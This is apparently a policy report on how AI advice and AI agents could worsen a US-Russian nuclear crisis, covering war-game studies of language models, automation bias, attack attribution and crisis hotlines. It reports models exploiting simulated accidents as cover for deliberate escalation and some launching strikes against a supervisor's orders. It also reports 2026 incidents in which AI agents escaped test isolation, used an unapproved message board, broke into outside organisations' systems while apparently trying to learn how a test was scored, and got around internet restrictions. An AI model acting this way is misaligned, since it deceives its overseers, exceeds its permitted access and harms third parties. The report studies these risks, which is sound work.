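Several things made the attack less dangerous than it sounds. Bombers are the slowest part of Russia's nuclear forces, and losing some of them left its silos, mobile launchers and submarines untouched. Russia had been firing conventional missiles at Ukraine from the same aircraft, so Ukraine had an obvious reason to attack them unrelated to nuclear war. Ukraine also had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. Moscow could take days to choose its response, because nothing was on its way to destroy the rest of the arsenal.

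The episode is evidence that Russia does not automatically act when its stated thresholds are crossed. But it is weak evidence of how Russia would behave in a crisis with Washington, when its commanders might have only minutes to judge whether a larger attack was coming.

Ukraine's strikes on Russian early-warning radars in May 2024 attracted less attention but may be a better guide to what could go wrong. Damaging a radar removes one way to check a satellite alarm, even though it destroys no nuclear weapons. An officer in Petrov's position might then have no independent evidence that the alarm was false.

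## AI advice in simulated crises

As an example of how armed forces might use commercial language models, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a staff officer at US European Command who gives a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks how to deter an attack. The model would not command any forces, but its answer could lead a general or a president to act sooner or more forcefully than they would have without it.

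Researchers have mostly studied this danger by having models play national leaders. A few have asked models for recommendations or tested whether people follow a machine's advice.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once, for a total of 329 turns.

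The two fictional states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has 1,944 nuclear warheads and a small army, while the other has 347 warheads and a very large army. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. Each then chose its real move without seeing the other's choice, and that move did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible moves ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with a big enough lead won the game.

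In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels in its 14 appearances.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

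The first column slightly overstates how often the models fired nuclear weapons, because it also counts threats to destroy cities, which rank above a tactical strike. All-out war happened three times, and Gemini chose it once. Payne writes in his main text that in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to all-out war, though some of his footnotes describe both as the model's choices.

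No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 available moves were concessions. The mildest move any model chose, returning to its starting positions, accounted for 6.9% of all moves made. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

The accident rule sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was a mistake. That side could have explained the mistake in its next public statement. But private notes from all three models include passages that treat the accident as cover for deliberate escalation or as a way to look dangerously unpredictable. An adviser that reasoned this way would make inadvertent escalation harder to stop.

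### What a deadline changed

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six of them. A government that tested this model only on slow-moving disputes would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious, but could have received very different advice during an ultimatum.

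The deadline may not explain the whole difference, because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, some of them very alarming. In one, each side is told that its opponent is preparing a nuclear first strike and that success requires "decisive nuclear action". But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in both of its games about mining rights, where its state risked losing an industry rather than its existence. That makes the deadline a more likely cause. The effect does not apply to every model, since Claude escalated about equally far with and without a deadline.

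A deadline in these games also differs from the time pressure on a human leader, because the models had fewer turns but no less time to think about each one. Payne's result therefore concerns how forceful a model's choices become when it faces defeat by a known deadline. It does not show whether a person who received such advice would decide faster.

The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour also misled its opponents. In two games, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2's last move would fall well short of nuclear war, citing GPT-5.2's record of failing to carry out its threats. GPT-5.2 then made the attacks that ended in all-out war. An AI adviser or human analyst that judged Russia by its past restraint could make the same mistake.

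### Earlier experiments

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each simulation began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and each country chose from 27 actions. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear strikes were rare.

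Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated US-Chinese crisis the same year. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on the scenario's wording and little on what their opponents were like. The game had no nuclear options, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Payne's own study had no human players for comparison, so it is unknown whether people playing its game would have used fewer nuclear weapons.

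Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025, including some designed to reason at length before answering. Some of these models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Rivera and colleagues had found no predictable pattern in the escalation, but Payne later found that each model had a recognisable style and that a deadline could transform it.

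### Recommendations for Washington and Moscow

Jensen and colleagues came closer to testing advice. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a war or a crisis between nuclear powers. Eight models each picked an action from a short list to recommend for a named country. In the escalation scenarios, the options ranged from no escalation through conventional threats and force to a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The researchers asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

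Because they changed only the country's name in otherwise identical scenarios, their results show how the advice differs between the United States and Russia.

| Model | Nuclear threat or use recommended to the US | Nuclear threat or use recommended to Russia | Questions with the same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.2% | 10.8% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.5% | 25.7% | 25% |
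| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.9% | 11.1% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.9% | 14.1% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.6% | 28.1% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.8% | 18.1% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.5% | 10.8% | 36% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 16.7% | 37% |
| All eight | 9.6% | 16.9% | 43% |

The last column covers the escalation questions for all nine nuclear powers, not just these two.

Every model recommended nuclear options more often to Russia. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its escalation responses. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference a bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and some differences in advice may be sensible. It could still mislead American planners who ask a model to play Russia in an exercise, because they might mistake the model's tendencies for evidence about Russia.

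The answers were also inconsistent. On 24% of the escalation questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asked the same question five times would have a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and could present it to the president as the model's answer.

Alarming language had a smaller effect than the choice of country. Adding text that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as an option increased the rate of nuclear recommendations by eight percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. This effect is weaker than that of deadlines in Payne's games, perhaps because a model answering a single question is not trying to recover from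 a losing position.

Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its responses to simulated crises, more often than any other model. Yet it advised against cooperating on nuclear arms control 69% of the time.

### Players and advisers

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in several of Payne's games, but recommended using them in fewer than one in 10,000 of its escalation responses in Jensen and colleagues' study. The number of turns cannot explain the difference, because at a rate of one in 10,000 per turn, even a 40-turn game would have less than a 0.5% chance of including a nuclear strike.

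The rules of the game probably explain much of the gap. In Payne's scoring, a threat to destroy cities was worth less than half its full value until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so first use made later threats much more valuable. The models did not see the scores, but they saw who gained territory after each turn. Payne found that the models never conceded, which may show that they were trying to win a game in which conceding would only have lost them territory.

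The same problem affects *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which nine models play a contest over an invented resource. Only one of the two countries has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game outright. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine played when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A model's refusal in ordinary conversation is therefore a poor guide to what it will recommend inside a military planning tool. Jensen and colleagues got answers without presenting the decision as a game. They asked for recommendations to real countries and recorded only six refusals in the whole study.

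People in war games also know that nobody will die, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that the more abstract a simulation is, the less moral judgment may enter it. But human players bring a fear of nuclear war to the game. It is unclear whether anything in a model's training has the same effect.

Fixed lists of options also distort the models' answers. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some escalation questions with "none of the above" added, the models picked it in 12 of 64 responses. Most of these answers combined or qualified the listed options, for example by pairing diplomacy with pressure. A real adviser could also ask for more information or suggest a private message to the other side, which the original lists did not allow.

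These experiments are therefore better at showing what changes a model's behaviour than at predicting how often it would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. Developers have also replaced most of the tested models, and the newer ones may behave differently.

### When people trust the machine

A model's advice matters only if somebody acts on it, and automation bias, the habit of trusting automated advice too much, makes that more likely. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice that is correct. As an example, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

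Kahn and colleagues tested both failings on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, right or wrong, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

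Cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the public did. They also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, switching in 8.5% of cases when told that it had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. This information made almost no difference to how often the public switched. Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education may protect officers against automation bias.

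That conclusion is plausible, but the cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice. The public managed 52%, which is hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The public also took the test in 2022, before chatbots became widespread, while the cadets took it in 2025.

The experiment is even weaker evidence about presidents. A cadet could check the algorithm's answer by looking at the wings again, but a leader has no similar way to check a prediction that Moscow will back down. Language models may also be more persuasive than the simple recommendation in this test. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that their advice comes with fluent explanations, which make it seem more credible. It also cites research that traces over-reliance to limited attention, and leaders have little attention to spare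 in a crisis.

Greater accuracy does not solve the problem of over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more such errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

### AI advice on both sides

These studies give some reason to fear that AI advice would make leaders more forceful in a US-Russian crisis, especially one with an ultimatum. The evidence that it would make them hastier is weaker, because none of the studies put a person in a nuclear crisis with a language model as adviser. But military software has already shortened some decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that, in the 2026 war against Iran, the US military's Maven system gave senior commanders targeting information in minutes instead of hours or days. Leaders could use the time saved to check the information or to strike sooner.

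If both governments used such tools, the chance of a nuclear recommendation would rise with each request. At the average rates that Jensen and colleagues found, if each side asked for advice once, the chance that at least one would be advised to threaten or use nuclear weapons would be about 25%. If each asked three times, it would be about 58%. These figures assume that the answers are independent and that the crisis resembles the test scenarios. Leaders could ignore the advice, but if one side did issue a nuclear threat, the threat would enter the other side's software as new evidence of danger.

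The result would also depend on which model each side used. In one of Payne's scenarios, about a test of alliance leadership, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond hints of nuclear use. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities, and their game ended after 16 turns. Washington and Moscow might not know which model the other was using. Russia might use GigaChat, which neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested, or a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek. DeepSeek's recommendations to Russia were among the most aggressive and least consistent. Russian officers might also get different answers in Russian. Jensen and colleagues asked all their questions in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* found that some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often in Japanese.

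Payne's Cold War setting does not fit today's Russia well. His Soviet-like state has a stronger army and far fewer warheads than its rival, so it has reason to keep a war conventional. Russia now has roughly as many warheads as the United States and weaker conventional forces than NATO, which gives it more reason to make nuclear threats early.

Governments could reduce some of these risks by testing AI advice before using it. A president's staff might have time to ask only once after a missile warning, but in a dispute that lasted days they could put the same question to several models many times, with and without mentioning the deadline, to see whether the recommendation changed.

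## Blaming the wrong party

An official who asks a general or a language model how to respond to an attack first has to say who carried it out. Attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack and on whose orders, often takes months. If Washington or Moscow got it wrong during a crisis, it could punish the other for an accident or for something a third party did.

### How investigators assign blame

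Investigators start with technical traces, such as malicious code, log files and IP addresses after a cyberattack, or wreckage and radar tracks after a drone strike. Traces of a cyberattack can take days to recover because intruders delete logs, and some of what remains may be fake. In February 2018, hackers disrupted the computer systems of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with code that imitated the tools of North Korean hackers. In 2020, American prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack.

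Analysts then try to identify the organisation behind the traces by comparing the code, targets and working hours with those of earlier operations. This can take weeks or months. Hacking groups copy each other's tools. They also rent computers abroad, so an American IP address shows only that the last computer in the chain was in the United States.

The hardest step is establishing that a government was responsible. Hackers may work for an intelligence agency, sell it their services or merely share its politics. Proof usually requires an informant or an intercepted order, and a government that has either will hesitate to reveal it.

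The legal test for holding a state responsible for the actions of a group it supports is also demanding. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed, trained and financed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. It held that this support did not make the United States responsible for everything the rebels did, because responsibility for an operation required effective control of it. But it ruled that the support itself was unlawful.

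Each step in attributing an attack adds doubt. Suppose investigators are 90% sure they have read the traces correctly, 80% sure of the group if the traces are right, and 70% sure that a government gave the order if they have the right group. The chance that all three judgments are correct is only about 50%. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution means reducing uncertainty, and that how far a government takes it depends on the political stakes. Those stakes are highest in a crisis, when governments also have the least time to investigate.

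### Catalytic war

Cold War strategists worried that a third party might draw the United States and the Soviet Union into war with each other, which they called catalytic war. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn discussed an ambitious state that hoped to profit from the ruin of both great powers, and a desperate one that wanted a great power to rescue it from a war it was losing. For example, a third country might secretly explode a nuclear weapon in an American port and leave Washington to blame Moscow.

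A third party could have started a war between the United States and Russia with a nuclear attack that one blamed on the other, but few countries had the weapons to do this, and radars and satellites made it easier to see where a missile came from. Far more governments and private groups can carry out a cyberattack, and its traces may point to the wrong party. But a cyberattack on a bank or a data centre does far less harm than a nuclear explosion, so it could start a war between nuclear powers only if they were already close to one.

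Kahn's third party acts on purpose. An AI agent or an electrical fault could have the same effect without anybody intending it.

### Russian claims that the West directs Ukraine

Ukraine is the most obvious third party. It has its own reasons to attack Russia and does so with American help, which gives Moscow grounds to ask how large a part the United States played in each attack.

Russian officials have said for years that the West is deeply involved in Ukraine's attacks on Russia. In July 2023 Nikolai Patrushev, then secretary of the Security Council, said US Cyber Command, the National Security Agency and a NATO centre in Estonia were planning and directing cyberattacks on Russia "under the Ukrainian flag". Al Arabiya's *Putin ally accuses US of planning cyberattacks on Russian critical infrastructure* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify this. In June 2025, days after Ukraine's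 drone attack on Russian bombers, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said the West had supplied weapons and target coordinates for recent Ukrainian attacks in Russia. The White House said Trump had not known about the drone attacks in advance, according to TRT.

The accusations became more specific in 2026. In April, Gazeta.Ru reported Medvedev as saying that dozens of Western countries were taking a "direct" part in the war. On 22 July Lavrov said that Washington was directly involved in guiding Ukrainian strikes to their targets, citing "Starlink and much else", according to *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. By mid-August the Russian government had asked Washington about American participation in organising and carrying out strikes deep inside Russia, and Sputnik's *Russia Awaits US Response on Its Role in Organizing Strikes* (2026) describes Lavrov as waiting for an answer. He also promised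 tougher action against Western arms supplies, according to Ynet's *Russia accuses US of helping Ukraine strike its territory* (2026).

The United States gives Ukraine intelligence, but whether Washington also chooses the targets is disputed. Under the International Court of Justice's test in the Nicaragua case, providing intelligence would not by itself make a Ukrainian strike legally attributable to the United States, though Russia could still object to the help.

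Zakharova made a different legal complaint about Denmark in July 2026. According to Vesti, she said that the IT Army of Ukraine, a group of volunteer hackers, had used Danish territory for attacks on Russia, and that Denmark had not answered a formal complaint with evidence attached. International law forbids states to knowingly let others use their territory to harm another state. But the complaint also shows how technical traces can point to the wrong party, because by her own account Ukrainians carried out an attack from a NATO country's territory.

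Moscow gives two incompatible descriptions of Kyiv. After drones hit the Kremlin in May 2023, the presidential spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that such decisions came from Washington and that "Kyiv only does what it is told to do", according to Daily Times' *Russia accuses US of masterminding Kremlin drone attack*. But according to a June 2026 Vesti headline, the Foreign Ministry claims that Kyiv is trying to bring Russia and NATO into conflict, which closely fits the definition of catalytic war. If Ukraine only follows orders, Russia should hold Washington responsible for each strike, but if Ukraine is trying to provoke a wider war, retaliating against Washington would give Kyiv what it wants. It matters a great deal which description Russian leaders believe in private, and their public statements do not settle it.

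### What Moscow said about the data-centre strikes

Russian officials mostly did not accuse the United States of the October 2026 strikes on Yandex and Sberbank. They had a good opportunity to do so, because the strikes damaged an industry in which the two countries compete.

On 13 October Peskov spoke of Yandex's "difficulties" and called the company strong, according to CNA's *Kremlin says the government is discussing Yandex's problems after Ukrainian strikes*. The next day he discussed the high cost of protecting data centres from Ukrainian strikes, Interfax reported. He had nothing to add to Sberbank's own comment on the attack, according to Prime. Putin met senior officials that day to discuss information security, but the Kremlin said the meeting was unrelated to the attacks, according to CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions*. Dmitry Perminov,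 a member of the upper house of parliament, blamed "the Kyiv regime", 7info reported. A security expert quoted by CNews saw an attempt to destroy the basis of Russian AI but blamed only an unnamed "adversary".

The clearest attempt to connect NATO with the data-centre war concerned data centres in Ukraine. After Russia hit a Datagroup site in Kyiv on 19 October, the military commentator Yan Gagin claimed that the site had processed NATO intelligence and run the AI that analysed it. Sputnik's *Russian Strikes on Data Centers Disrupt NATO Intelligence Support for Ukraine* (2026) presents this as expert opinion and offers no evidence. The claim served to justify the strike, and Gagin does not speak for the Russian government.

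Moscow may have held back partly because Washington and Kyiv were openly quarrelling about Ukrainian strikes that week. The Russian outlet Vzglyad reported on 12 October that the United States had threatened to block arms deliveries because of attacks on oil refineries, and that the *Financial Times* had described a similar threat to stop sharing intelligence. If Washington had to threaten Kyiv over its strikes, it was probably not ordering them. But a suspicious reader might also conclude that Washington could have stopped the data-centre strikes and chose not to.

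Even an attacker's intended target can be hard to identify. Yandex's Sasovo data centre stands in the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies the defence industry, and it was at first unclear which of the two Ukraine had aimed at, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. The Sberbank site is close to the Balakovo nuclear power station, according to CNA. A navigation error of a few kilometres could have made a strike on the unfinished data centre look like an attack on a reactor. President Zelensky's talk of retaliation on 8 October removed some of the doubt, though he would not give details, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest*.

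### AI agents that entered outside systems

Several times in 2026, AI agents that American companies were running with little supervision entered or probed other organisations' computers without being told to.

The largest case began on 11 July, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to be isolated. Over three days the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

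Anthropic's models caused other breaches. On 30 July the company disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. It disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters. Agents have also reached government systems, including an Australian portal. AP reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites during the summer.

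| Incident | Date | Discovery or disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traces it to its agents on 20 July | 9 days from the start |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations | From April | Anthropic discloses it on 30 July | At least three months for the earliest |
| OpenAI's agents probe US government sites | Summer | OpenAI discloses it by 25 September | Weeks or months |
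| OpenAI's agent gets around internet restrictions and contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI reports it by 25 September | At most 5 days |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from Fortune, and the dates for the last case come from the Press Trust of India. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible. If an investigator had called OpenAI on 17 July, an employee could have honestly denied any involvement. The September case is more encouraging because OpenAI stopped the training run and reported the problem within days.

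None of the known victims had reason to fear a war with the United States. The American government was dealing with a domestic company, and Australia is a close ally.

### If the system were Russian

Suppose an American company's AI agents enter the network of a research institute near Moscow that writes software for Russia's early-warning radars. Russian security officers find hundreds of coordinated intruders using computers in the United States. The officers cannot know that the agents are looking for the answers to a test.

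On the third day, Moscow asks Washington for an explanation. The White House checks with its intelligence agencies and truthfully denies responsibility. On the ninth day, the company discovers that its agents did it. Washington has to correct its denial, and Moscow has to decide whether the correction is true or a cover story that took six days to prepare. A detailed report of the kind published on Hugging Face would follow in the seventh week. It might show from the agents' messages that no government was involved, but a Russian general might not trust an American company's records or an American evaluator.

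As with a missile alarm, analysts' conclusion about who is responsible depends heavily on whom they already suspected. Suppose Russian analysts consider three explanations for a hack: American intelligence, an AI agent acting alone, and other hackers who rented American computers. Their starting probabilities are 20%, 5% and 75% in a quiet period, and 60%, 5% and 35% in a crisis. They then find that the traces lead straight to an American AI company. An agent acting alone would leave such traces 90% of the time, and other hackers 10% of the time. For American intelligence, the figure is 10% if analysts expect spies to hide their origin, and 50% if they expect spies to use the company as cover.

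| Situation | Initial suspicion of US intelligence | After the trace, if spies would hide their origin | After the trace, if spies would use a company as cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 20% | 14% | 45% |
| Crisis | 60% | 43% | 79% |

All the inputs are invented, but the same trace lowers suspicion under one assumption and raises it under the other. The analysts could not determine which assumption is right from anything found inside the network. Even 79% is only the probability that American intelligence broke into an institute, not the probability of a nuclear attack. Analysts who believed that figure might still take the institute's network offline as a precaution or stop trusting the radar software, and either step could leave Russia with poorer warning during a crisis.

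Russian experts know that AI agents can act alone. On 16 September TASS quoted Alexander Stepanov, a military specialist at a state academy in Moscow, as saying that OpenAI's agents had hacked outside systems "without human command". That makes it easier to believe that nobody ordered the intrusion. But Stepanov also said that American leaders accept such dangers as long as Washington controls military AI, and he took American talk of emergency shutdowns as a sign that AI is deeply embedded in military command. Someone who thinks this way could accept that explanation and still hold the US government responsible.

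International law would not normally treat a private company's mistake as an act of its government. If a military agency's own AI agent exceeded its instructions, the government would probably be responsible, because states are responsible for what their officials do even when those officials disobey orders, but lawyers would have to extend that rule to software. Russia would also need to know whether the agent belonged to a company or a military agency, and a classified American programme would have no public record to check.

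### Accidents that look like sabotage

In September 2025, a fire that started in backup batteries at a South Korean government data centre knocked 647 public systems offline. If a similar fire broke out in Moscow in late 2026, officials there would reasonably suspect a drone attack before a battery fault.

An attack and an accident can look the same at first. When Yandex's Sasovo site failed on 8 October, customers received notice of an "incident" and power-supply problems that had begun at around 1:31 a.m. The Kyiv Independent reported that the company did not initially give a cause, although local reports described drones and a large fire. The notice alone was consistent with an ordinary electrical fault.

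Training runs often fail for innocent reasons. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, and attributed most of them to hardware. That is about one interruption every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Engineers are used to this, so a single failure is unlikely to alarm them. But sabotage could go unnoticed among so many faults, and engineers might need weeks to find out why a model had stopped improving.

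Russian developers have more reason than most to suspect sabotage. Because of sanctions, some of their chips arrive through third countries. Chips that have passed through several unknown dealers may be faulty, and their owner cannot rule out tampering. The threats of secret sabotage that MAIM relies on would add to the suspicion, because a government that had announced its willingness to disable AI projects would be the first suspect whenever one failed.

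Russia has already blamed a foreign navy for an accident. In August 2000 the nuclear submarine Kursk sank during an exercise in the Barents Sea, killing all 118 people on board. Senior Russian naval officers said it had probably collided with a NATO submarine, and American and British submarines had been in the area. Almost two years later, the official Russian investigation concluded that one of the Kursk's practice torpedoes had exploded.

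### Do governments wait?

The best argument against worrying too much is that governments usually take their time. Putin did not retaliate against NATO over the sinking of the Kursk, and several other incidents ended similarly.

| Incident | What investigators eventually found | Time taken | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions into US military networks, February 1998 | Two Californian teenagers and an Israeli hacker | Weeks | Arrests |
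| Sinking of the Kursk, August 2000 | A faulty torpedo | Almost 2 years | None against NATO |
| NotPetya cyberattack, June 2017 | Russian military | About 8 months | Sanctions |
| SolarWinds hack, discovered December 2020 | Russian foreign intelligence | About 4 months | Sanctions and expulsions |
| Nord Stream pipeline explosions, September 2022 | Ukrainian suspects | Almost 2 years | Arrest warrants |

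The 1998 case came closest to a dangerous mistake. The United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, and some officials suspected Iraq of trying to disrupt the deployment. In the Nord Stream case, Putin blamed "Anglo-Saxons" within four days, long before German prosecutors identified a suspect, but Russia did not attack Britain or the United States.

Quick, angry accusations have also passed without military consequences, so what Moscow says about American responsibility is a poor guide to what it will do. Peskov blamed Washington within a day for the drones that hit the Kremlin, and he warned that the incident could lead to escalation, according to RT's *Intel points to Kiev in Kremlin drone strike* (2023). American officials denied involvement, and Russia took no military action against the United States.

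Denials are not much more informative. According to *Argumenty i Fakty*, in November 2026 Peskov dismissed as absurd Danish and Swedish media reports connecting Moscow with cyberattacks on refrigeration in Europe. He would have said the same whether or not the reports were true.

With good physical evidence, governments can assign blame quickly and accurately. When a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów in November 2022, early press reports said it was Russian. By the next day, the Polish president and the head of NATO had said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Radar data helped settle the matter before anyone acted. It would be harder to establish blame in time after a cyberattack.

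The five cases in the table are too few to prove that waiting is typical. Even if such incidents led to war 45% of the time, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that all five ended peacefully. The true rate is surely far lower, because the United States and Russia have hacked each other for decades without going to war. But hardly any of those intrusions were discovered while either side feared an imminent nuclear attack.

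Governments have sometimes acted before they knew what had happened. On 4 August 1964, American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats. President Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, although officers on the scene had begun to doubt the reports, and historians now agree that the attack did not happen. In 1898 the battleship Maine exploded in Havana harbour. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, and within ten weeks the United States was at war with Spain. A Navy study in 1976 concluded that the cause was probably a fire on board.

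North Vietnam and Spain could not destroy American cities, and many Americans already wanted to fight Spain. American and Russian leaders have far more reason to wait for the evidence before attacking each other. Waiting is hardest if the incident seems to have damaged a country's ability to retaliate, as an intrusion into early-warning radars might, because taking time to investigate would then seem to help an attacker.

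## Crisis communication and limits on nuclear automation

A government that suspects an attack can more easily wait for evidence if it can ask its rival what happened and get a reply within minutes. The United States and Russia have built several channels for this since 1963. The United States, Britain, France and China have also declared that humans should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both measures could slow a crisis without limiting how capable AI becomes.

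### Six US-Russian channels

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a hotline for emergencies. It carries text rather than speech, which gives translators time and leaves a record of the exact words. The hotline began as a pair of teleprinters, and engineers later added satellite links, fax and a form of email. Each government must promptly deliver incoming messages to its leader.

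The 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War requires each country to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Each country must do the same if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it finds signs of interference with those systems.

The duty to report interference could cover interference by AI. If an American company's AI agents got into Russia's early-warning radars, and Moscow thought the intrusion could lead to war, it would have to tell Washington at once. But Moscow would decide for itself whether the risk was that serious, and reporting the intrusion would mean admitting a weakness in its defences to the suspected culprit.

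The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement forbids crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other navy's ships. Officers can take complaints to the other side's naval attaché and discuss them at yearly meetings. The agreement restricts what ships do near each other without limiting how many either navy has. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military vehicles in *AI and International Stability* (2021).

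In 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that exchange written notifications around the clock. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one in the Defence Ministry. A 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area.

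The 2013 cyber arrangement, announced by Presidents Obama and Putin, had three parts. Technical teams would share information about malicious software, the two governments would use the risk reduction centres to ask about serious cyber incidents, and a secure telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. The first Trump administration abolished the coordinator's post in 2018.

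| Channel | Who uses it | Evidence on whether it still works |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | Heads of government | In November 2024 Peskov told TASS that a secure presidential line existed but was not in use |
| 1971 accidents agreement | Both governments, mainly through the hotline | Has no expiry date |
| 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement | Navies | Renews itself every three years unless one side gives notice |
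| 1987 risk reduction centres | Duty officers | Carried a Russian launch warning in November 2024 |
| 1988 launch notifications | Duty officers at the centres | Russia said in March 2023 that it would go on sending them |
| 2013 cyber arrangement | Technical teams, duty officers and senior officials | A Russian security official said in April 2022 that Washington had closed the channel |

The hotline may still work even if it is idle, and Trump and Putin have spoken by telephone several times since Peskov's remark. The evidence that the 1971 and 1972 agreements are still in use is weaker, because officials can stop using a treaty that remains legally in force.

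None of the six arrangements depended on New START, so they did not end when it expired in February 2026. But much of the centres' work had come from the treaty. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under it between 2011 and early 2023, when Russia suspended its participation. With fewer routine messages to exchange, the centres' duty officers get less practice for handling an urgent one.

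### The warning before the Oreshnik strike

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile can carry nuclear warheads, and nobody watching the launch could have told from its flight that it carried none. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Russia's nuclear risk reduction centre had sent the Americans an automatic warning 30 minutes before the launch. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received brief notice through nuclear risk reduction channels.

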